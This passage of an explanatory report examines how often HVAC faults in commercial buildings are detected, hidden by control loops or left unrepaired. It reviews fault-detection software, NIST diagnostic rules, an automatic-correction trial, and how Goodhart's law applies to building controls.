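If the software monitors an AHU for 366 days and reports a fault on 183 of them, the figure for that AHU is 50%. The researchers averaged this figure over the AHUs that had the fault at least once. If three AHUs have a fault 20%, 80% and 60% of the time and a fourth never has it, the fault affects 75% of the AHUs, for an average of 53% of the time. Multiplying these two percentages gives 40%, the average over all four AHUs.

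### What the software reported

On an average day, 40% of the AHUs and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. Over a month, an AHU had an average of three different faults and a terminal unit about one. Buildings averaged 245 reported faults a month. Each fault was counted once per machine per month, even if it recurred.

The figure of 245 is a poor guide to a typical building. The paper calls it a mean in one place and a median in another, but the averages per machine imply a mean of about 239, so "mean" is almost certainly right. *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports from the same data that the middle half of buildings had between 27 and 274 faults a month. The mean is close to the top of that range, which suggests a few very large buildings pulled it up. Buildings had between 1 and 1,778 monitored machines.

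The faults were also concentrated in a minority of machines. About a third of the AHUs (34%) accounted for 80% of AHU fault-days, and the same was true of terminal units. In one building, 20 terminal units accounted for 80% of terminal-unit fault-days, while 16 had no reported faults.

Some buildings were much worse than average. *How Faulty are Commercial Buildings?* (Crowe, 2023) describes an office with 8 AHUs and 175 terminal units that had 98,234 fault-days in a year, or about 269 reports a day. A hospital with 47 AHUs and 818 terminal units had 443,308, or about 1,215 a day. Both buildings averaged more than one report per machine per day.

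### The most common fault was visible

The most common AHU fault was a mismatch between the supply air temperature and its setpoint. The software reported it at some point on 55% of the AHUs, and no other fault affected more than half. The air was too warm or too cold, or its temperature failed to follow a change in the setpoint. The unit with the overridden chilled water valve had this fault even before the override.

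In a mismatch, the controller fails to meet its own proxy, and anyone can see this by comparing two numbers on the operator's screen. That failure is enough to explain why the system performs badly, without any subtle difference between proxy and goal. In the museum vault, by contrast, the supply air temperature stayed on target, which hid the waste.

Based on the published figures, roughly 11% to 24% of AHUs had this fault on an average day. In the AHUs where it occurred, the software reported it at least 20% of the time on average, and the highest average for any AHU fault was 43%. Multiplying both figures by the 55% of AHUs that had the fault gives the range. Since 40% of AHUs had some fault on an average day, about a quarter to three-fifths of those had a visible mismatch. The estimate is rough because the software monitored some units for longer than others, and not every product checks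 for every fault.

The two most common faults in terminal units were an abnormal room temperature and a faulty room temperature sensor, each affecting 46% of units. Where the room temperature was abnormal, the software reported it between 21% and 29% of the time. On an average day, it therefore reported this fault in 10% to 13% of all terminal units, or at least a third of those with any reported fault.

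### How many faults were hidden

Crowe and colleagues divide faults into behaviour-based ones, in which the software detects a symptom without locating its cause, and condition-based ones, in which it identifies a component. This division cannot separate visible faults from hidden ones, because a condition-based fault such as a stuck cooling valve may still leave the supply air plainly too warm. They also applied the labels inconsistently. Of the 21 faults that affected at least 20% of AHUs, they called four behaviour-based in 2022 and 12 in 2023.

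Sorting the same 21 faults by what a feedback loop can conceal gives a better idea:

| Common AHU faults | Kinds | Does the controlled reading show the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply air temperature or duct pressure off its setpoint, or too little cooling capacity | 3 | Usually |
| Sensors | 5 | Often not, if the loop relies on the faulty sensor |
| Valves | 3 | Not while another coil or valve can compensate |
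| Dampers | 3 | Not while the coils can compensate |
| Others, such as errors in the sequence that uses outdoor air for cooling | 7 | Depends on the fault |

Up to 11 of the 21 kinds of fault could therefore be hidden, and only three are clearly visible. But these figures count kinds of fault, not faulty machines, and the most common kind is visible.

Valve faults show the difficulty of going further. The software reported cooling valve faults on 35% of AHUs and heating valve faults on 22%. Both figures combine leaking valves with valves that stick or keep opening and closing, so the share with a leak like the vault's is smaller. Neither fault is among the six that Crowe and colleagues found to be both common and persistent, so where they occurred, the software reported them less than 20% of the time on average. On an average day, then, fewer than 7% of AHUs had a reported cooling valve fault,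 and fewer than about 4.5% had a reported heating valve fault. (The records also include a separate group of coil valve faults that do not specify heating or cooling, so the true figures may be higher.)

The software can also miss a leaking valve on many days, as the summer tests in Iowa showed. It reports a fault only when it recognises a symptom, and a missed setpoint is about the easiest symptom to recognise. Hidden faults are therefore probably more common, relative to visible ones, than these records suggest.

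Supply air temperature sensor faults were among the six common and persistent faults. Software can easily detect a sensor that has frozen or disconnected, but one that reads 2°F too high is much harder to find because the control loop keeps the biased reading on target. The study does not report how large the sensor errors were and recommends measuring them in future work.

Crowe and colleagues suggest that missed faults are probably not a major practical problem because the software already reports so many. That may be true for an operator with more reports than anyone can investigate, but it is not a safe assumption for someone estimating how many faults are hidden. Hundreds of reports about missed setpoints are no evidence that the software has also found the leaks and small sensor errors.

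### How long the faults lasted

Software reported 18 kinds of air handling unit (AHU) fault at least 20% of the time on the units that had them. Supply air humidity faults were the most persistent of these, at 43%. Three kinds of terminal unit fault exceeded 50%: those involving carbon dioxide sensors, room humidity and cooling. The most persistent faults were not always the most common; humidity faults, for example, affected relatively few AHUs.

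These percentages do not show how long any single episode lasted. An AHU with a fault on 183 of 366 days might have had one six-month breakdown, or a problem that came and went every other day. The breakdown might need one repair, while the intermittent problem could be a badly tuned control loop that malfunctions only in certain conditions. Crowe and colleagues did not establish why some faults persisted.

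The weather can also make a fault that is present all year appear intermittent. An outdoor air damper that is stuck shut is in the correct position on a very hot day, so the software may report nothing until the weather cools. In Crowe's 2022 example of a failure to cool, the software reported the fault an average of 11.2% of the time over the year, but the standard deviation between months was 5.9 percentage points, more than half the average.

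The percentage of time faulted is therefore closer to a minimum than to a true duration for hidden faults, but it may be too high for visible ones because an hour's deviation during a morning start-up counts as a whole fault-day.

### Checking the software against the machines

Some of the reported faults did not exist. Ebrahimi Fakhar, Yuill and colleagues (2021) planned for this in *Analysis of Automated Fault Detection and Diagnosis Records* by pairing the large set of software records with manual inspections of a few of the same buildings to reveal any bias in the records.

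*Field measurement-based validation of fault diagnostics for commercial building HVAC systems*, by Ebrahimifakhar, Chen and colleagues, describes the first visits, which were to two shops with 49 rooftop units between them. One software product monitored both shops. The inspectors found stuck dampers, disconnected or inaccurate sensors, loose fan belts and other problems. They also found faults the software had missed and others it was not designed to detect.

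In one of the shops, the software classified all 27 carbon dioxide sensors as faulty, but inspectors found that nobody had ever installed them. A missing sensor produces a false report every day until someone corrects the software's settings, so it looks like an extremely persistent fault. Carbon dioxide sensors in rooms were also among the most persistent faults in the main study. The researchers asked the software providers which buildings lacked optional sensors but could not always find out, so some of that persistence may come from sensors that do not exist.

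Other errors have less obvious effects on the totals. A lost network connection can look like a frozen sensor. A single stuck damper can produce two reports, one for outdoor air use and another for mixed air temperature. Products also have different thresholds, so one may report a 3°F deviation that another does not.

The early site visits are too few to give an error rate for the whole dataset. Crowe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that preliminary results from further visits showed that the records were generally accurate. Later inspections in the same project, covering six software providers, again found false reports and missed faults but good overall agreement. The figures of 40% and 30% therefore reasonably describe what this kind of software finds, but they are too imprecise for small differences between faults to mean much.

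The buildings may also be unrepresentative. All of them had fault detection software, which most small buildings lack. Crowe and colleagues suggest that owners who pay for such software may run better buildings than average, in which case faults would be more common elsewhere. But faults would be less common elsewhere if owners bought the software because their buildings already had problems, as some may have.

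### What engineers recommended in 151 buildings

In PNNL's review of 151 buildings, engineers examined each building's control system instead of relying on automatic fault reports. Katipamula and colleagues reported that almost every building had something to improve. The 20 most common measures each applied to between 23% and 74% of the buildings. Eight of them concerned air-handling units, and the others concerned operating schedules, hot and chilled water, and room controls.

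The need for these measures was not strongly correlated with a building's age, size or type. Katipamula and colleagues concluded that the need depended on how people operated the building. This is some evidence that such problems do not mainly affect old buildings with worn-out equipment.

However, some recommended measures are improvements rather than corrections of faults. Katipamula and Fernandez's full list of 147 measures covers faults such as leaking valves, faulty sensors, forgotten overrides and separate machines that heat and cool the same space, but it also includes installing variable-speed fans, replacing single-pane windows and painting a dark roof white. A building without these improvements may be working as its designers intended.

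The most common problems in this review also differ from those in the fault records. They include missing schedules, no lower temperature setting at night, and no reset for duct pressure, supply air or hot water. These can all waste energy while every reading stays on target. For example, if nobody programs an air handling unit to stop at night, a correctly working control loop will keep supplying air at 55°F to an empty office at 2 AM.

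The most common fault in the software's records is a visible failure to meet a target, whereas many of the most common recommendations in PNNL's review concern targets or operating hours that were themselves wrong. This difference comes partly from the methods. Fault detection software often compares a machine with its existing settings, but an engineer who asks what a building is for can question its schedule.

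Software can also check settings if someone supplies a standard for them. In one of the field tests that Granderson and colleagues report, a program compared the temperature setpoints of 250 terminal units with the site's written policy and found 30 cases outside the permitted limits. In such a case, a thermostat could keep the room exactly at a setpoint that the policy doesn't allow.

The owners of 69 of the 151 buildings carried out some or all of the recommended measures. The implementation rate was 60% for schedules, 50% for room controls, just over 40% for air handling units and hot water, and 35% for chilled water. This order makes some sense because an operator can change a schedule at a keyboard in minutes, while work on a chilled water system may require new equipment.

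The median saving in these 69 buildings was 12% of the building's total energy use, worth $1.75 per square metre (about 16 cents per square foot) a year. Savings ranged from almost nothing to about 50%. The median might have been higher if owners had carried out every measure, but the buildings were not a random sample. About 80 buildings had hosted PNNL training sessions, and PNNL had helped to carry out improvements in the rest. About half were in a programme for the GSA, the owner that also supplied data to Crowe and colleagues, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

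### Estimates of national waste

National estimates depend heavily on what counts as waste:

| Estimate | Energy a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues (2005), cited by Kim and colleagues | 0.7 quadrillion Btu | Faults in commercial buildings |
| PNNL's simulation study (2017) | 4 to 5 quadrillion Btu | Better control and operation |
| Katipamula and colleagues (2021) | Up to about 5.4 quadrillion Btu | All energy use considered excessive |

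The 2005 estimate is that faults cost nearly $14 billion a year and waste energy equal to about 4% of the 17.8 quadrillion Btu that Kim and colleagues give for the whole commercial sector.

PNNL's estimate is six or seven times as large. CleanTechnica's *US Commercial Buildings Could Cut Energy Use 29% With Widespread Controls* (2017) reports that the measures would save an average of 29% of a commercial building's energy, or 4% to 5% of all the energy the United States uses. Srinivas Katipamula, one of the study's authors, told the outlet that building controls "often aren't properly programmed and are allowed to deteriorate over time". His remark covers both controls that were wrong from the beginning and controls that drifted later.

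The 29% comes from simulated buildings. Granderson and colleagues explain that the measures' individual savings add up to 42.5%, but that the simulation gives 29% when it combines them, because some measures save the same energy. For example, a better fan setting saves nothing when an improved schedule has already turned the fan off. The measures also include resets, which many buildings never had, so the 29% is not an estimate of energy lost to broken equipment.

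Actual projects have saved less. Crowe and colleagues cite median savings of 6% from commissioning, in a study of more than 1,500 buildings, and 9% from fault detection software. The difference between these results and 29% includes undetected and unrepaired faults, but also improvements the projects never attempted. Buildings with the software may have been more efficient to begin with. None of these totals separates visible faults from hidden ones, so they cannot show how much of the waste occurred while the controls were meeting their targets.

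## How operators find faults and why many are left alone

A fault lasts until someone notices it and someone then repairs it:

duration = time until someone notices + time from then until the repair

Better detection would have helped Ellis's museum, where nobody knew about the leaking valve in the vault until Ellis studied the records. The staff of the Bay Area office already knew that their hot water ran all night, because they had chosen to run it, so better detection would have told them nothing new.

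### Six ways to find a fault

Operators learn about faults from complaints, alarms, energy bills, recorded trends, physical tests and diagnostic software. Each is good at finding some faults and poor at finding others:

| Source | Faults it tends to catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Rooms that are too hot, cold, stuffy or noisy | Waste that leaves people comfortable, and faults in empty rooms |
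| Alarms | Readings outside a limit, stopped equipment | Biased sensors, and any fault the control loop can offset |
| Energy bills | Large or sudden increases | Small faults, and old ones that already look normal |
| Recorded trends | Leaks, oscillating valves, equipment running at night | Faults in quantities that nobody records |
| Physical tests | Biased sensors, jammed dampers, leaks | Faults that matter only in other weather |
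| FDD software | Readings and commands that contradict each other | Small faults, faults with no sensor nearby, and wrong settings that it accepts as correct |

Some building operators rely on little more than complaints, which require no instruments, to find faults. Andersen, Melgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and drivers for implementation of automatic fault detection and diagnosis*, interviewed 29 experts at 26 companies that supply HVAC equipment, controls and software, mostly in northern Europe. They sorted the companies' services into seven levels. At the lowest level, people find faults only through occasional complaints and manual inspection, and maintenance consists of scheduled jobs such as changing filters.

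Energy bills can reveal a fault, but usually only a large one. The median saving in PNNL's 69 buildings was 12% of energy use, or about 16 cents per square foot, which implies energy costs of roughly $1.33 per square foot. At that rate, a 100,000-square-foot building would spend about $133,000 a year. A leak like the vault's, at a little over $4,000, would add about 3% to that bill, and a cold winter could easily add more.

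Recorded trends can reveal small faults, as Ellis showed, but they can miss rapid changes if the recording interval is too long. In field tests that Schein describes, a researcher and the maintenance staff at a university museum watched a heating valve open and close several times faster than the graph showed. The system recorded the valve's position only every 15 minutes, so most of the movements fell between records.

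Physical tests give the best evidence about causes. Lucht ruled out leaking reheat valves by measuring the air on both sides of the coils, and could not have done so from alarms or bills. But each test takes someone's time and covers only the conditions on that day.

### One of NIST's rules, step by step

FDD software can make some of the same comparisons continuously. NIST's rule set for air handling units, which Castro and colleagues tried on their twin units in Iowa, has 28 rules, each describing a condition that should not occur in a healthy unit. House, who described the rules in 2001, wrote that they can catch quite obvious problems that go unseen because something else in the system offsets them or because operators have too much raw data to review.

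The software uses the valve and damper commands to work out which mode the unit is in, then applies the rules for that mode. Suppose the unit is cooling with outdoor air alone, so both water valves should be shut. Between the mixed air sensor and the supply air sensor, the heat balance is:

heat gained by the air = heat from the fan + heat from the heating coil − heat removed by the cooling coil

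Neither coil should be adding or removing heat, so the fan should account for the whole rise in temperature. The rule therefore reports a fault if:

|T_supply − T_mixed − rise across the fan| > threshold

Schein recommends allowing 2°F for the fan and using a threshold of 3.6°F. If the mixed air is at 50°F, the supply air should be at about 52°F. The rule reports a fault if the supply air reads 57°F, which leaves 5°F unexplained, but not if it reads 55°F, which leaves only 3°F.

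This rule found a leaking heating valve on the roof of a private office building. The supply air was about 3°C (5.4°F) warmer than the mixed air, although the controller had commanded the valve shut. The control loop had hidden the leak by letting in more cold outdoor air, which kept the supply air at its setpoint.

Subtracting 1.1°C for the fan leaves an unexplained rise of about 1.9°C, slightly below the 2.0°C threshold that Schein recommends based on the trials. The recommended settings might therefore have missed this leak, though the 3°C figure is approximate.

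The museum vault would have been just as close to the fault limit. Its unit was using chilled water with the outdoor damper at its minimum. In that mode, the software reports a fault if the supply air is warmer than the mixed air temperature plus the fan rise and a threshold. With mixed air at 65°F, a fan rise of 2°F and a threshold of 3.6°F, the limit is 70.6°F, and the supply air averaged about 70°F. With the 1°F fan rise assumed earlier for the vault, the limit would have been 69.6°F and the software would have reported the leak. Another rule checks whether heating and cooling valves are open together, but it would have missed the leak because it relies on the valve commands.

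The software is also designed to report faults slowly, because temperatures swing when a unit starts or changes mode. It waits 90 minutes after occupied hours begin and another 60 minutes for the mode to settle, and the rule's condition must then hold for 60 minutes. The first such report of the day therefore comes at least three and a half hours into occupied hours. A unit that changes mode every 90 minutes would never trigger a rule that applies to only one mode. A separate rule covers frequent switching, but only above seven changes an hour.

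When the outdoor-air rule reports a fault, someone still has to find the faulty part. Either temperature sensor could be wrong, or either coil's valve could be stuck or leaking.

### Adding up small errors in terminal units

Terminal units have fewer sensors, so NIST's companion tool for them uses a different method. Every minute it compares an error, such as the gap between the actual and intended airflow, with the error that is normal for that unit:

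score = (error − expected error) / usual variation

new total = old total + score − 3, but never less than 0

Subtracting 3 makes the tool ignore ordinary variation. The tool raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, and it resets the total to zero every six hours so that small, steady errors do not eventually set one off. A second total does the same for errors in the other direction.

In Schein's example, a terminal unit with a maximum airflow of 1,000 cubic feet a minute delivers 150 more than it should. The expected error is zero and the usual variation is 20, so the score is 7.5. The running total grows by 4.5 a minute and passes 1,000 after 223 minutes.

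The recommended settings are much less sensitive to temperature. The usual variation for a room is 1°F, so a room that stays 5°F above its cooling setpoint adds 2 to the total each minute. The total reaches 720 after six hours, then resets without an alarm. The error has to reach almost 5.8°F before the tool raises one.

For a reheat valve that leaks when shut, the expected warming and the usual variation are both 2°F. The air would have to warm by about 13.6°F to set off the alarm. The software at the Glendale hospital, by comparison, flagged a leaking valve after one hour at 5°F.

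Schein explains that the recommended settings for both tools favour missing some real faults over raising false alarms. Most buildings have few people to investigate reports, and staff who receive too many false alarms stop trusting the software and ignore real faults too. An owner with more staff can choose more sensitive settings.

### The field tests

*Application of Control Charts for Detecting Faults in Variable-Air-Volume Boxes* (Schein, 2003) reports that, in emulation and laboratory tests, the terminal unit tool found every fault the researchers introduced, plus two they had not intended, and raised no false alarms. The results from real buildings were harder to interpret, because nobody had a full list of the faults to compare with the alarms. *Results from Field Testing of Air Handling Unit* (Schein, Bushby and colleagues), a first field study of both tools, found a wide variety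 of faults in data from several buildings.

In the later tests, which Schein reported in 2006, the tools ran on manufacturers' controllers. The eight sites, which included offices, college buildings, a laboratory and the museum, had 13 air handling units and 1,224 terminal units in total. One federal office building in California had 1,000 of the terminal units.

Schein presents 33 faults as a representative subset of those the tools detected. They include drifting sensors, stuck dampers, a slipping fan belt and a room thermostat set far too high. The report is good evidence that simple rules find real faults in working buildings. But it gives no count of false alarms or of faults the tools missed, so readers cannot calculate the tools' accuracy from it.

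The alarms often left most of the diagnosis to the staff. The "low airflow" alarm for terminal units comes with a list of nine possible causes. In the cases Schein describes, investigators traced this alarm to six different problems:

- an airflow setting left over from a larger terminal unit
- a slipping belt on the central fan
- a network failure that kept the central fan switched off
- a supply duct that was too small
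- a flexible duct that had partly slipped off
- a central fan that was too weak

Only two of these faults were in the terminal unit or its duct connection. In the other four cases, a technician who went straight to the ceiling damper would have found nothing wrong there.

Sometimes all the causes the tool listed were wrong. At an office with some light industrial space, the supply air temperature fell well below its setpoint early one evening, and the tool suggested an error in the control program or its tuning. The staff found neither. The rooms needed little cooling, so the total airflow was low, but the toilet exhaust fans kept removing the same amount of air. Outdoor air replaced it and made up a growing share of the supply.

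The staff did repair many of the faults. They recalibrated a sensor, replaced broken damper motors and cleared debris from the tubing of an airflow sensor. Before they cleared the debris, the measured flow of warm air was exactly on target, but the true flow was too low. The tool detected this fault only because the room was cold.

Other faults had to wait. At one site, staff added a cooling system fault to a contractor's list. At the California office, the chiller ran only when several air handling units needed it, so if only one unit needed cooling, it could go without. When Schein wrote, the site was still developing a project to change this.

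Staff at a federal office and laboratory building already knew about one of the reported faults. They had overridden the outdoor air damper to keep it partly closed, because in some weather the unit could not heat or cool the full amount of outdoor air. The override protected the rooms' temperature and humidity but reduced ventilation. The software's report was correct, but releasing the override would have made the rooms less comfortable.

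These sites probably responded better than most buildings would, because their staff had agreed to investigate what the tools reported, and at several sites someone reviewed the records weekly or monthly.

### Why staff leave known faults alone

Sometimes staff receive more fault reports than they can investigate. If a building has 245 reported faults a month and each takes an hour to investigate, that is more work than one full-time person can do. Andersen and colleagues note that alarms with fixed limits often produce so many false reports that operators cannot easily pick out the important ones.

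Both NIST tools let the user switch off individual alarms, so that a fault staff know about but will not repair soon does not keep setting them off. This is sensible, but an operator who silences the low airflow alarm because a duct is too small will also get no warning if the unit's damper later jams.

The California office automatically sent reports to a maintenance system as work orders. Schein points out that a work order is more visible than an alarm and lasts longer, but that a false one does more harm for the same reasons.

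Reports can also be hard to understand. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnostic tools whose output mixes codes, abbreviations and ordinary sentences. Many tools also label symptoms as faults. "Abnormal supply airflow", for example, is a symptom that might come from a weak fan or a jammed damper, so a technician can't tell from it what to repair. To make reports more consistent, Chen and colleagues compiled a shared vocabulary with separate lists of 469 faults, 468 symptoms and 447 impacts. It is not yet known whether using it will lead to more repairs.

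Even a clear analysis may not persuade an operator to act. For *Does a knowledge gap contribute to the performance gap?* (2022), Markus, Hobson and colleagues showed 11 operations professionals the results of several kinds of analysis of data from the buildings they managed. Only two were interested in changing the controls. Markus and colleagues suggest that the others may not have known how to use the results, and that people who run buildings tend to avoid risk.

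It makes sense for operators to avoid risk, because they get the complaints if a change goes wrong, while someone else gets the slightly lower bill if it saves energy. However, 11 people are a small sample, and some of the nine may have been right to leave their controls alone.

A lack of training can cause faults as well as leave them in place. *Common human errors in design, installation, and operation* (Torabi, Gunay and colleagues, 2022) combined a literature review with evidence from practitioners. According to Andersen and colleagues' summary of the study, the engineers who program the controls often lack training and leave the control sequences poor or unfinished, and operators then do not fully understand the systems they inherit.

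Torabi and colleagues also found that diagnostic methods had difficulty detecting errors in the control logic. NIST's rules did detect two such errors, in a federal office and a college building, where the program opened the chilled water valve while the outdoor air damper was only partly open. Those commands contradict each other. A program that is consistently wrong, such as one that cools an empty building all night, is harder to detect with rules like these.

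Responsibility for a repair may also be unclear. Andersen and colleagues found that some companies detect faults but leave the customer to fix them. They also describe a conflict between owners and tenants, in which the owner pays for the diagnostic software but the tenant gets the savings. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2022 slides, one software company lists among its challenges the unclear roles of the system that runs the building and the software that supervises it. An operator may not know which of the two should change a setpoint.

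Some faults may not be worth repairing. The experts told Andersen and colleagues that customers leave faults alone because they face no penalty, see little benefit and lose little money. The biased sensor in the earlier example wasted about 18 cents of cooling an hour, or $540 over 3,000 hours. If an engineer needs a day to find and replace it, at a cost of $1,000, the repair takes nearly two years to pay for itself. It would pay for itself sooner if the extra reheat is also large.

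Operators often have to judge a fault's cost from its symptoms. A fault that leaves every room comfortable looks harmless whether it wastes $50 a year or $5,000. A cost estimate in each fault report would help, although faulty sensors can ruin such estimates, as PNNL found in its federal field test.

People may also prefer not to have the information. One software supplier told Andersen and colleagues that those who installed or maintain a system don't welcome fault reports, which can make it hard to get access to a building's data. A heat pump company was wary of showing householders its product's measured efficiency. The supplier expected that people who saw 3.8 on the display, after reading that the product tested at 5.0, would call to complain, even if the installation or the weather explained the difference.

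Successful monitoring can create a similar problem. A diagnostics company reported that once savings have levelled off, customers ask every year whether they can cancel the service, although few cancel. Customers see a building that works well and a monitoring fee, but not the faults that the monitoring prevents.

All these explanations come from suppliers, who may find it easier to blame their customers' attitudes than their own products. The study by Markus and colleagues provides more direct evidence from operators, but it included only 11. None of these studies measures how much each reason contributes. PNNL's implementation rates ranged from 35% to 60% depending on the type of measure, so inaction is common, but the rates do not separate lack of time from lack of money or doubts about the advice.

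Regulation may change some of these incentives. Danish rules require large buildings to have automation that detects faults and notifies the operating staff, where this is feasible and affordable, with a deadline of the end of 2025 for existing buildings. The notification requirement, as Andersen and colleagues describe it, does not ensure that faults are repaired.

### Software that makes the correction itself

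If the delay comes after detection, one remedy is to let the software fix the fault. Pritoni and colleagues tested this between late 2019 and early 2021 in two buildings in Berkeley, one in Vancouver and one in Atlanta. They tried seven routines:

| Routine | Equipment | Origin of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an operating schedule | 2 units | Testers created it |
| Release a manual override | 7 units | Testers created it |
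| Restore a room temperature setpoint | 9 units | Testers created it |
| Retune an oscillating control loop | 1 terminal unit | Testers created it |
| Ignore requests from rogue zones | 4 air handling units, 211 terminal units | Arose naturally |
| Reset the duct pressure | 2 air handling units, 163 terminal units | Existing control left room for improvement |
| Reset the supply air temperature | The same equipment | Existing control left room for improvement |

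Pritoni and colleagues give the total as 225 pieces of equipment, although their figures for the four buildings add up to 226. The total makes the trial sound broader than it was, because the four routines that corrected deliberate faults involved only 12 pieces of equipment. Nearly all the rest were terminal units in Berkeley, most of which were included because the resets counted their requests.

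In one of the setpoint tests, the testers lowered a room's setpoint from 21°C to 19°C at 5 PM on 20 August. The room cooled to 19°C within two hours and stayed there. Because the control loop was meeting its target, an ordinary alarm would not have gone off. The software detected that the setpoint differed from its stored value. It restored the setpoint at 11 AM the next day, and the room returned to 21°C.

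The schedule routine failed in its first two tests. In one test, which began on 1 July, the testers deleted a unit's Friday hours, which ran from 6:30 AM to 5 PM. The software had identified the missing hours by 15 July, but its first attempt to restore them failed because the building's control system stored schedules in a form the software did not handle properly. The company changed its code in August, and the correction worked on 21 August.

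The researchers had expected schedules to be among the easiest things to correct, because BACnet has a standard format for them. But manufacturers had implemented it differently, and some systems began the week on Sunday and others on Monday. A mistake of that kind could prevent a correction or write Friday's hours to the wrong day.

Retuning the one oscillating loop took more work and was only partly automatic. The temperature of the air leaving a terminal unit was rising and falling more than 15 times an hour. The software moved the heating valve from 45% to 65% open, measured how the air temperature responded, and calculated new constants for the control loop. The facility manager then entered the constants by hand, and the oscillation stopped.

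The three continuous routines in Berkeley ran for more than a year, and the site kept them permanently. Pritoni and colleagues reported that the routines were more efficient than the old controls, but did not measure the savings precisely. The later runaway suppression at another site suggests that such routines may not be safe in unusual conditions.

### The approval step and the interviews

The software did not correct schedules, overrides or room setpoints until a person approved. The screen showed the current value beside the recommended one. The operator could restore the recommended value or confirm that the current value was right, which made it the new recommendation. The software also kept a log of its corrections.

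This arrangement saves the operator from opening a separate control program and finding the right setting, which may be enough to get a simple fault fixed. It also lets the operator tell the software about a deliberate change. But someone still has to read the report and make a decision, so it helps less in a building where nobody has time to look.

Pritoni and colleagues also interviewed seven providers of diagnostic software and two facility managers. The interviewees agreed that needing a person to make each correction causes delays and lost savings. Several providers thought automatic correction would help small teams most, and one expected it to become the main way many organisations act on more of their fault reports.

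They worried about security and accountability. Building owners and operators disliked the idea of outsiders changing settings remotely, particularly in military and healthcare buildings. Interviewees recommended making every action visible, asking on-site staff for confirmation, and starting with owners who already used diagnostic software. Seven interviewees were sellers and only two were managers, so the interviews are a better guide to what the industry hopes for than to what operators want.

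### What the trial leaves open about detection

The trial is fairly good evidence that software can correct a wrong setting once it has the right value and permission to write it. After the two early failures, every routine worked in at least one building without reported harm. None of the routines repaired a leaking valve, a jammed damper or a biased sensor, because such repairs usually need a person with tools.

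The researchers separated correction from detection so that missed faults and false alarms would not confuse the results. Their procedure even allowed them to assume a fault was present if the correction did not require a real one. The study therefore does not test how well software finds faults, and the researchers did not intend it to.

The software detected the problem in all nine tests where it had a way to do so. But the testers had introduced seven of those problems deliberately, and knew exactly what they had changed and when. Detecting a changed schedule, override or setpoint mostly requires comparing two stored values, which is far easier than recognising a small leak from noisy temperatures. The trial also did not measure how often the software would flag correct settings.

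False alarms matter more when the software can act on them, because a mistaken correction changes a building that was working properly, while an operator can simply ignore a false report. Pritoni and colleagues therefore recommend testing detection and correction together.

The recommended values can be wrong too, because the software takes some of them from the building's operating history. At Lucht's museum, it would have recommended a supply air setpoint of 51°F based on that history. If a new operator had repaired the ducts and raised the setpoint to 60°F, the software would have reported the change as a fault and offered to undo it.

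## Whether these failures are cases of proxy optimisation

A setpoint copied from a building's past, a sensor that reads high and a room with a constant demand for air all leave a controller acting on the wrong number. In a broad sense, all three are proxy optimisation, because the controller chooses its actions to improve a proxy, as even a simple thermostat loop does. Goodhart's law makes the stronger claim that optimising a measure makes it less reliable.

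### The four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) builds on an earlier post by Garrabrant and divides such failures into four variants. Manheim and Garrabrant count something as a Goodhart effect only if optimisation causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

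In their notation, G(s) is how good a state s really is and M(s) is the metric's value in that state. A regulator who cannot observe G accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and optimises harder by raising c. For a cooling loop, M could be minus the distance between the reading and the setpoint. Feedback then keeps the machine in states where M is close to zero, its maximum.

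The first variant, called regressional, is selection noise. If M = G + noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. When the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, noise accounts, on average, for half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

The old reset in Berkeley fits this variant well. It set the duct pressure by the most open damper among about 80. If each damper has a 2% chance of being stuck open, the chance that at least one is stuck is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Because the rule always followed the most extreme reading, it would usually follow a broken damper. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since one can allow for the noise in advance. ASHRAE's practice of ignoring the first few requests is a crude way of doing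 so.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The rooftop units with gas burners had a similar problem because their supply air sensors became erratic in heating mode. But cold weather, rather than a search for better readings, put the units into that mode. The learning program used by Naug and colleagues is a closer match, since they steered it away from unusual actions, for which its model of the building could be wrong.

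The causal variant occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills in one place can change the wind the builders relied on. The duct pressure reset could similarly undermine the rule that ignored rooms short of air, because the reset itself causes shortages. In August 2025, however, a power failure started the trouble.

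Metric manipulation is one form of the causal variant, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grade without teaching anything. The comfort score in the Vanderbilt simulation allowed this because it depended on the program's own supply air command rather than on room temperature.

The last variant, adversarial, requires someone with different goals who responds to the measure. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, is people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Valves and dampers have no goals, so only people could be the adversary in a building. An occupant who sets a thermostat to 66°F to get more cooling is a mild example.

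Most of the documented faults fit none of the four categories. The vault's leaking valve, the forgotten damper override and the heat lost from hot water pipes did not come from anyone optimising a measure. The supply air temperature never indicated how much energy a unit used, so optimisation could not have weakened a relationship between the two.

### Why the comparison is still useful

A building's owner may not care whether optimisation caused a proxy gap. The owner's concern is that every reading can be on target while the building fails to serve its purpose, and the building cases show this happening with ordinary equipment. Anyone who judges any system only by its proxy could likewise miss that it is failing.

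Good control can also make hidden faults more common without causing any of them. Suppose heating valves start leaking in 5 of every 100 units each year. If the cooling coils are too weak to compensate, people complain and someone repairs each valve within a month, so about 0.4 units in 100 have a leak at any time. If the coils compensate perfectly and each leak lasts four years, about 20 in 100 do. The valves start leaking at the same rate, but the better-controlled buildings have nearly 50 times as many leaks at any time.

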